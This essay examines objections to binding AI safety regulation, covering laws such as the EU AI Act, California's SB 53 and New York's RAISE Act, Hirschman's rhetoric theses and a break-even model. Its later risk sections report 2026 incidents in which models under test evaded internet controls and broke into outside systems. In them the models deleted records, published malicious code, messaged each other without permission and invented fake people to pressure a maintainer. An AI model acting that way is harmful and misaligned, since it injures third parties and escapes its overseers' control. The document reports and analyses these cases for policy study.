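# Objections to Binding AI Safety Regulation: Flexibility, Futility and Escalation

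## What binding AI safety rules are and who objects to them

A binding AI safety rule is a safety duty on AI developers that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. The duty may be light, such as publishing a safety plan, or heavy, such as keeping a finished model off the market. The European Union, China and three US states have adopted such rules since 2023. The US federal government has not, and relies instead on voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that developers can withdraw without legal penalty.

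Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Lawmakers can decide who falls under a rule in several ways, including by revenue or by a compute threshold, which applies duties only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. In 2026 New York replaced its compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with one that, like California's, covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

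Opponents of binding rules may still accept that AI can cause harm. Steven Koonin, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, grants that capable AI systems give the public legitimate grounds for concern. In *Regulating AI Development*, he disputes whether the proposed responses are "well matched to the structure of the problem" (Koonin, 2026). Judging this means comparing a rule with its baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. In the United States, the baseline includes AI companies' own testing, their agreements with the White House, and lawsuits such as the class action that OpenAI faces over the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

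### How strict a rule can be

Disclosure is the mildest kind of duty. The developer must publish how it handles severe risks and report accidents, but may otherwise build and release what it likes. According to the Illinois Senate Republicans (2026), Illinois's new law requires large developers to post a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent firm. The audit goes a little beyond disclosure because an outsider checks whether the company complied, but it does not by itself prevent the company from building or releasing a model.

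Mandatory testing goes further because it requires someone to examine the model as well as the paperwork. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it would create a programme within the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems, and developers would have to take part.

A test has more force if a bad result can keep the model off the market. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 did not allow a large developer to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning that at least 100 people die or suffer serious injury, or that the damage reaches $1 billion. Under a clause like that, the developer judges the risk first and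 the state can challenge that judgement afterwards. Under a licensing system, an official must approve a model before anyone can release it. The legislature repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with a new article in 2026, according to the bill published by the New York State Senate.

The strictest rules would limit the pace of development by capping or delaying the training of new models. None of the laws in force does this, but the idea has supporters. One is Dario Amodei, head of the frontier developer Anthropic, whom Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centres, which would slow AI indirectly by restricting the supply of computing power.

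Whether a measure is binding is separate from how strict it is, so a voluntary measure can be more demanding than a binding one. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the federal government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. This testing is fairly demanding, but Fortune (2026) reported that developers take part only if they choose to. Koonin notes that the order also expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

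Some cases mix voluntary and binding rules. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is optional, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents the code as a way to meet duties that bind those providers whether or not they sign.

### What is in force or agreed in December 2026

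- The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission of them and assess and mitigate systemic risks.
- China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that companies offer to the public in China.
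- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers.
- New York's RAISE Act is law but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
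- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, received Governor JB Pritzker's signature on 6 July 2026. Its audits, which begin on 1 January 2028, are the feature that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out as going beyond the California and New York laws.
- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) dates from 29 September 2026. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the AI developer that belongs to SpaceX, and it is voluntary.

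Unlike the other measures, the accord is a voluntary commitment in the sense that matters here, and Trump's description of it as "morally binding" can mislead. The one-page text commits the companies to internal controls, outside evaluation and review by an independent committee of the board. The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing any of this, as Duball reported the next day in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. However, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord does include an outside audit, which only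 one of the three state laws, Illinois's, requires.

The binding rules also differ greatly in strictness. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is €3 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate models directly and order corrective measures. According to ComplianceHub, a website for compliance staff, it can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which would make the Act much stricter than a disclosure rule.

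California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's 2025 bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final act reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million. A large developer could pay these fines easily, so any effect the state laws have probably depends more on publicity and the threat of legal proceedings.

It is also unclear how long the state laws will last. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The White House has since urged Congress to override such laws by statute, but Congress remains at an impasse.

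### The objections and who makes them

The simplest objection is that binding rules are unnecessary because developers already behave responsibly. Trump said when announcing the accord that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Read the deal*. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, called the self-regulatory framework "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but acknowledged that it leaves questions open. However, companies have kept earlier promises very unevenly.

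The flexibility objection is that law is too slow or rigid for AI, so discretion serves safety better. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological advancement had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. Koonin objects more specifically to making formal safety tests a condition of release. He thinks such tests are unlikely to work because the risks are so broad, a single model has so many uses and development is so fast.

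Others object that rules delay AI development or make it more expensive, so the public loses some of the benefits or gets them later. Sacks has called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", in a post that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted, and Trump has promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

The futility objection is that a rule will not reduce the risk, because others will build the technology anyway or developers will evade the rule. Koonin makes this objection, arguing that inspectors have nothing to look for that compares with a uranium enrichment plant, because researchers publish their training methods, cloud companies rent out computing power, and anyone can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in seconds. If he is right, a national rule will lose part of its effect as the activity moves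 to developers or countries the rule doesn't cover, a problem called leakage.

The escalation objection is that a safety rule raises the risk, mainly by helping less careful rivals or intensifying a race. If true, it is the most serious of the objections. Koonin expects democracies to comply openly with an international regime and authoritarian states to treat it as optional, so the regime would hold back the competitors of the states he worries about most. Trump has a related but different concern. He describes AI as a contest with China that has no "second place", and he fears losing the lead, whether or not an accident becomes more likely.

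Developers are divided. Mark Zuckerberg has distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, but that is an objection to the strictest kind of rule and is little evidence of his view of disclosure. Amodei wants a slower pace. Both signed the accord and described it as "a start", so a company's signature on it is poor evidence of its views on legislation.

It also matters which rule an objector has in mind. Koonin does not contest regulating how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. Even for frontier development, he accepts that domestic oversight "can create transparency and accountability for actors within a jurisdiction". He disputes that such oversight could restrain AI development worldwide. His futility argument has real weight against a national cap on the pace of training, but much less against a disclosure law like SB 53, which can inform the public about companies in California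 without changing anything in Beijing. People who quote such arguments against "AI regulation" in general claim more than he does.

### Hirschman's classification and its mirror image

Several of these objections are much older than AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert O. Hirschman examined the opposition to three waves of reform: the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. He found that opponents used the same three theses each time. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the condition it is meant to improve. The futility thesis is that it will have no real effect on the problem, and people who argue this often question the motives of those who keep trying. The jeopardy thesis is that the reform endangers an earlier achievement too valuable to risk.

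The escalation objection is a perversity thesis, and the futility objection is a futility thesis. The cost objection resembles the jeopardy thesis because it claims that regulation would endanger American innovation. The objections that rules are unnecessary or too rigid fit less well. Someone who thinks a rule is unnecessary disputes what would happen without it, while someone who thinks law is too rigid may want as much safety as the rule's supporters but prefer another tool.

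A rule can't both have no effect and make things worse, so the futility and perversity objections are consistent only if they apply to different developers. Koonin makes both, writing that certain approaches are "not merely futile but counterproductive". A rule could fit this description by having no effect on a reckless developer abroad while slowing a careful one at home. Whether that is worse than having no rule depends on how much the careful developer slows down and how close behind the reckless one is.

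Hirschman found that reformers, like their opponents, have stock arguments. One is the synergy illusion, the idea that good reforms always reinforce each other. Another is the thesis of imminent danger, which holds that only urgent action can prevent disaster. A third is the belief that history is on their side and the reform will come sooner or later.

All of these appear in the AI debate, and not only among people who want binding rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the synergy argument to support self-regulation when he said at the White House that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sounded more like a typical reformer when he told NPR that liability, regulation and a change in race dynamics were "the only way" to reduce the risks of AI to Americans.

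Classifying an objection as an example of the perversity thesis does not refute it, even though people made the same argument against extending the vote. If opponents make an argument against every reform, hearing it again is weak evidence that it holds in the present case, but it is no evidence that it fails. Some reforms do fail in the way their opponents predict. Koonin's own examples from arms control are mixed. States signed the conventions against chemical and biological weapons and then violated them repeatedly, whereas the effort to contain nuclear weapons slowed their spread without preventing it. Forecasts of complete futility or full success would both have been wrong about nuclear weapons.

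The same applies to warnings of imminent danger. Reformers have often issued them, sometimes falsely, but in 2026 AI models did break into outside companies' systems. Hirschman advised assessing the risks of acting and not acting together, and admitting that nobody can know either with certainty. An opponent who predicts that a particular AI rule will cause escalation has to identify the rival who would gain and estimate by how much. Supporters who predict catastrophe have to identify the harm that the rule would prevent.

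## How to state an objection so that it can be tested

Nobody can test the claim that "regulation will lose us the AI race" as it stands, because it leaves open which regulation the speaker means and how the loss would come about. Objections to reform often stay in this form. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), a paper on Hirschman's three theses, concludes that evidence sometimes supports them but that they are often "evidence-free speculations". To find out whether an objection is more than that, it helps to fill in the missing parts in a fixed order:

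1. Name the exact rule, including whom it covers and what they must do.
2. Name the baseline.
3. Name the harm that the rule targets, such as the theft of a model's weights or the use of a model in cyberattacks.
4. Write out the mechanism by which the rule would fail, as a chain of events with no link missing.
5. Say what observation would count against the claim.

Even without a new rule, a government may restrict what developers do, and people tend to overlook this when they choose a baseline. In June 2026, the US federal government blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos model. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that it then released the model to companies and agencies after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Investors and executives complained about ad hoc decisions of this kind. Mark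 Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation because "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Compared with that baseline, an approval procedure with a fixed deadline might speed up some releases.

How burdensome a bill looks also depends on what it is compared with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. The proposal adds several duties compared with having no law, but for a company that already has to comply with the state laws, it adds few and stops the states from going further. Someone who objects to its cost would need a separate estimate for each comparison.

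Federal agencies are supposed to do this kind of work before they regulate. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), the White House budget office's guidance on weighing costs and benefits, has a section on developing a baseline. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025) reports that the administration rescinded that version and reinstated the 2003 one. It also describes substantial noncompliance by agencies with the circular's requirements, so the regulators' own estimates need checking too.

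Writing out each step of an objection's mechanism usually shows which step is weakest. For example, an opponent might say that a testing rule is futile because developers will leave. This objection assumes three things: testing costs enough to make a developer move its training abroad, the developer keeps selling to the same customers, and the rule no longer applies to it. The third assumption is false if the rule covers everyone who sells in the market, wherever they train.

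The observation in the fifth step has to be something that could happen, preferably by a certain date. For example, if no developer has moved within two years of the rule taking effect, the opponent was wrong or at least exaggerated. If an opponent would treat departures as proof that the rule is harmful, and the absence of departures as proof that it is ineffective, no evidence could count against the objection. Supporters can make the same mistake by treating every accident as a reason for stricter rules and every year without one as a sign that the rules work.

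### The break-even test

Even if the mechanism is real, its effect may be too small to matter. The following inequality is only illustrative, but it separates the quantities that people disagree about.

Let h be the expected harm, at baseline, from developers whom the rule covers, and let f be the expected harm from those outside it. The rule removes a fraction r of h, raises f by a fraction d, and has other costs c, in the same units as the harm. Without the rule, the total is h + f. With it, the total is (1 − r)h + (1 + d)f + c. The rule is worth having if the second total is smaller, which simplifies to:

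rh > df + c

The largest increase in outside harm that the rule can cause before it stops being worthwhile is therefore d = (rh − c)/f.

With the invented values h = 10, f = 10, r = 0.3 and c = 1, the rule prevents 3 units of harm and costs 1, leaving a net benefit of 2 before counting any harm it causes elsewhere. The break-even d is therefore 0.2, meaning the rule is worth having unless it makes outside developers more than 20 per cent more harmful. If f is 30 instead, the break-even d falls to about 0.07.

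Opponents often point out that the most dangerous developers are the ones a rule can't reach. This is a claim that f is large, which does not defeat the rule by itself. If d is zero, df is zero however large f is, and the rule in the example still saves 2 units. A large f matters because even a small d can then make df large.

Adding h and f makes sense for harms that can happen repeatedly, such as cyberattacks, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that covered developers have a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe and a rule cuts this to 7 per cent. If outside developers independently have a 10 per cent chance of causing one, the overall risk falls from 19 to 16.3 per cent, so most of the benefit remains. If their chance is 90 per cent, the overall risk falls only from 91 to 90.7 per cent. The argument that others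 will do it anyway is strong in the second case, but an opponent who relies on it has to defend a very high estimate of the danger from outside developers.

The objections concern different terms:

| Objection | What it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules are unnecessary | h is already small, or r is small because developers already do what the rule requires | A covered developer breaks a safety promise that the rule would have enforced |
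| Flexibility | r is small because the required measures go out of date | The regulator updates the measures in time, or developers can meet the duty in new ways |
| Cost | c is large | Release dates and spending barely change once the rule applies |
| Futility | r is close to zero, or harm merely moves from h to f | Covered developers change their conduct and the same activity does not reappear elsewhere |
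| Escalation | d is above the break-even level | Rivals outside the rule neither gain ground nor cut their safety work |

Some effects have to be counted in more than one term. A developer that moves abroad to escape a rule takes its harm with it, so h falls and f rises, and an assessment of the rule has to count both changes. Drag can also count in two terms, with the money and the delayed benefits in c and any extra harm from less careful rivals who catch up in d. Researchers use race models, in which competitors trade safety for speed, to try to work out when that extra harm is large. A bad rule could also make r negative, for instance by moving engineers from useful safety work to useless paperwork.

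Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, especially for catastrophes that have never happened, so benefit-cost analysts use break-even calculations. They work out how large an unknown quantity would have to be to change the decision, then consider whether a value that large is plausible.

Supporters of rules need to estimate the terms too. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that with stakes this high, we should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. This is a good reply to someone who assumes that h is close to zero, but it doesn't settle r, because a particular rule may do little to reduce a serious danger. The same caution applies to d if the rule might help a reckless rival.

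### Taking apart David Sacks's statement on Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which quickly topped a ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Sacks, who no longer had the title of AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, responded on X the next day. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes most of the post. The post makes several claims that need different evidence.

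Sacks began by saying that a Chinese model had taken first place on the Frontend Code Arena for the first time. The model, K3, did take first place, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sacks added that K3 was "scoring at or near the frontier" on other benchmarks. That was fair for general ability, since K3 came third on a broader index of intelligence, according to TNW's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows how you lose* (2026). It was less true of hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government testing bodies. They published it six days after Sacks's post, so he could not have taken it into account.

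Sacks then wrote that America was "tying itself in knots", referring to bans on new data centres, state regulation and the push for federal approval of models before release. These were at different stages. California's disclosure law was in force, but New York's was not, and Illinois's governor had signed that state's law only eleven days earlier. Federal pre-approval was still a proposal. Five weeks before Sacks wrote, Anthropic had suggested that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still treated a federal regulator as a future body.

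If Sacks's central claim, "This is how you lose the AI race," meant that regulation explained K3's success, he was almost certainly wrong about pre-approval, because no such rule existed. California's law could in principle have slowed developers, but he did not identify any delay that it caused. The block on Mythos is better evidence that government action can hold up an American model, but it was an executive branch decision, not the result of the kind of statute Sacks was opposing.

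There are other possible explanations for K3's success. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of industrial-scale distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks but also blamed US immigration policy for scaring away talent. Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that AI regulation is the reason. Regulation may still have had an effect, but we can't tell from K3's ranking which explanation is right.

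A more charitable reading is that Sacks was making a forecast. In June he had argued against "an FDA for AI" because the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. That claim is much easier to test because it includes a mechanism and a size. On his figures, a one-month delay would use up 11 to 17 per cent of the American lead.

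But that calculation depends on what the rule delays. If a developer can train its next model while officials review the current one, each model comes out a month late and the loss stays at one month, whereas if the review holds up training, the loss grows with each model. Sacks's estimate of the lead has also changed. He earlier put Chinese models "maybe three to six months" behind, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*, and was already arguing for light regulation. Either lead may be short enough to justify the same policy, but he has not said how large a lead would make a delay acceptable.

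Sacks also warned that other countries "won't play by our rules" if America slows itself down with regulation. US regulators do not directly control what a Chinese laboratory releases, so in the break-even test an American rule leaves f unchanged. But the escalation objection requires the rule to increase f, and Sacks's warning gives no reason to think it does.

Sacks's last argument was that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet" and that it could win AI the same way "while addressing risks in a targeted way". The internet is a single case, and its risks were different. The part about addressing risks is a significant concession, because it means Sacks is not against every rule. He would have to say which rules count as targeted before anyone could apply his argument to a bill.

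We can test his objection by restating it as three predictions. A law requiring federal approval before release would delay American frontier models by several months more than the existing voluntary vetting, which takes up to a month. Customers would then switch to Chinese models that anyone can download and run, and misuse would rise because those models have weaker safeguards. The joint government report partly supports the last prediction, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they did not compare the two sets of safeguards.

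The restated objection would fail if reviews took only a few weeks or if few customers switched. It would also be weaker if Chinese developers relied heavily on distillation, because delaying an American release would then also delay their access to the outputs they copy.

### Which objections conflict

A rule that developers ignore or evade without effort can't also make them lose the race, because it doesn't slow them down. Hirschman made a similar point about welfare payments, which can harm the poor in the way critics feared only if the money reaches them. A reviewer in Chronicles, a conservative American magazine, doubted that the perversity and futility theses exclude each other in the modern welfare state.

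The reviewer's doubt is reasonable if "futile" means only that a reform fails to achieve its aim. For example, an approval office that takes two months over every model and never finds a fault would have an r of zero, but it would still burden developers and might help rivals. So when an opponent calls a rule futile, it helps to ask whether they mean that it won't change what developers do or that the changes won't reduce the risk. Only the first claim conflicts with the escalation objection.

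Whether other objections can be combined depends on the details. Someone who says that developers already do everything a rule requires can't also say that compliance would be ruinous, unless the expense lies in proving compliance, for example through outside audits. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with. If he is right, such rules would barely slow Anthropic down, and the US could lose its lead only if they held back other American developers on whom that lead depends. That depends on whom the rules cover, and the revenue threshold in the California and New York laws exempts most start-ups from the duties on large frontier developers.

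Opponents can also present conflicting objections as alternatives. They can coherently argue that developers will probably evade a rule, and that if developers don't, the rule will slow them down too much. But each claim then needs its own evidence, and the opponent can't add the two harms together. Two members of a coalition can also oppose the same bill for incompatible reasons without either being inconsistent, although at least one of them must be wrong.

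A similar test applies to supporters who promise that developers will hardly notice a rule and that it will greatly reduce the risk. Both claims can be true if developers have neglected an easy precaution, but supporters should then be able to name it and explain why developers have not already taken it.

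## Where the risks come from and which of them a rule can reach

The break-even test separately counts harm from developers covered by a rule and harm from everyone else. To know which count a danger belongs in, we have to know how it arises.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made an early attempt to sort the dangers. They distinguished malicious use, in which someone intends the harm; an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems; organisational risks, meaning accidents in complex systems and the organisations that run them; and rogue AIs, which their developers cannot control. For misuse they proposed restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable; for racing, regulation and international coordination; for organisational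 risks, audits and better information security; and for rogue AIs, mostly research.

The three wrote that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk on their list, and they used invented stories to show how each might unfold. Some of these risks have since produced real cases. The race differs from the other three causes because competition does damage only when it leads a company to skip a test or ignore a warning, so it makes more sense to treat it as something that worsens the others.

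### Deliberate misuse

Someone who misuses a model to cause harm has to get hold of a capable one, get past its safeguards, use it for a task they could not manage alone, and then carry out the attack. A rule on developers can act on the first two steps, by keeping the model away from most people or requiring stronger safeguards. The last step is mainly a matter for other laws, such as controls on dangerous biological materials.

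Hendrycks and colleagues worried most about biology. They cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and feared that AI assistants would multiply that number many times. How much models help a novice is disputed. They also argued that when many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious may decide the outcome, and this argument matters more for what a rule can reach. If five developers restrict a model and a sixth publishes an equally capable one, a would-be attacker can use the published model.

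There is already some evidence that AI is being misused for hacking. In May 2026 Google stopped an attack on a web administration tool after finding signs that the attackers had used AI to help write their code, according to the news report *Google ai zero day exploit stopped*. It was the first time Google had found evidence of AI use in an attack of that kind.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both open models are Chinese, so if only American developers had to restrict a new hacking ability, attackers might find an open substitute within months. Software makers could use that time to fix flaws. The figures cover only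 hacking, and the delay could be longer or shorter in biology.

### Loss of control during tests

An accident at a developer can happen without anyone meaning harm. A company gives a model a difficult task, the model tries to finish it in a way nobody intended, the barriers around it fail, and nobody notices in time to stop it. This happened at several companies in 2026.

In July, OpenAI models taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach largely to the models trying to cheat by looking for solutions online. The models kept working on tasks that looked impossible, communicated with each other without permission and adopted each other's goals. They obtained limited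 private data from Hugging Face and credentials for its systems, but the breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to OpenAI's investigation.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Within two days of starting, it found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them connected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

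The incidents caused real damage. In one case, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database using the company's leaked credentials. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in test records that its first search had missed.

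Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It revised that assessment in September after closer study, concluding that its models had shown "biased reasoning", explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

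Meta and Google had similar incidents. CTV News reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave it internet access. Meta's statement at that stage did not describe any harm, and the company promised a full retrospective once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular. The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

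Irregular says that the breaches at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were the same issue. For OpenAI, this presumably refers to tests it ran with Irregular rather than to the Hugging Face breach, in which the models had to defeat controls to get online. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the pattern was mostly a problem at one supplier. That is a fair account of how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But it does not explain why a model kept attacking when it had good evidence that the target was real.

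The UK incident helps separate the two faults, because Irregular's mistake played no part in it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with several models. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

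AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it. Its investigators could not establish how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Developers may be able to train this behaviour away, though progress is uneven. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models. But AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

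The incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that public versions have. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal setup could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. The incidents are much stronger evidence that a developer can lose control of a model while testing it. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model, like the ban on unsafe deployment in New York's 2025 bill, would not have covered these tests. A rule that requires more testing could cause more such accidents, unless it also sets standards for isolating and monitoring the models.

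### Organisational failure

OpenAI staff saw warning signs well before the breach. In late May, a team noticed models leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. They fixed part of the problem, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it used by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

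AISI made a different mistake. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Sociologists call one form of this problem normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a safety standard come to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. Diane Vaughan developed the concept in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

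Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They describe four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle to the next release.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because large organisations divide up their work.
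- Erosion of independent oversight leaves companies checking themselves.

Their evidence that these mechanisms can cause disasters is good. Besides Challenger, they examine the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Official investigators studied all three cases in detail. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. But all three main cases ended in disaster so, as the paper acknowledges, they do not show how often such drift ends in failure rather than causing no harm or being corrected in time.

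The evidence that AI companies are drifting now is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite four works to support the claim that people arguing for caution now bear the burden of proof. Three of these date from 2018 or earlier, so they can't document how today's frontier developers behave. Barkett and colleagues also point to safety researchers who resigned in protest and to companies' repeated revisions of their safety policies. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that a company learning from experience would revise its policies too.

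The paper proposes a way to tell whether companies are learning or letting their standards slip. Companies that are learning would change their policies after new safety findings, while those whose standards are slipping would loosen their policies after a competitor's move. Anyone could check this against the published versions of the policies, but the paper leaves that to future work.

The 2026 incidents offer some evidence both ways. OpenAI's unheeded warnings in May look like structural secrecy, and AISI's outdated judgement looks like false assurance. AISI sells no products, so commercial pressure can't be the only cause. But afterwards OpenAI paused some of its training and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test, and AISI tightened its controls on internet access.

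In October, Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the same access to its internal systems that Anthropic employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). This is a counterexample to the claim that outside oversight is eroding, although the arrangement is voluntary.

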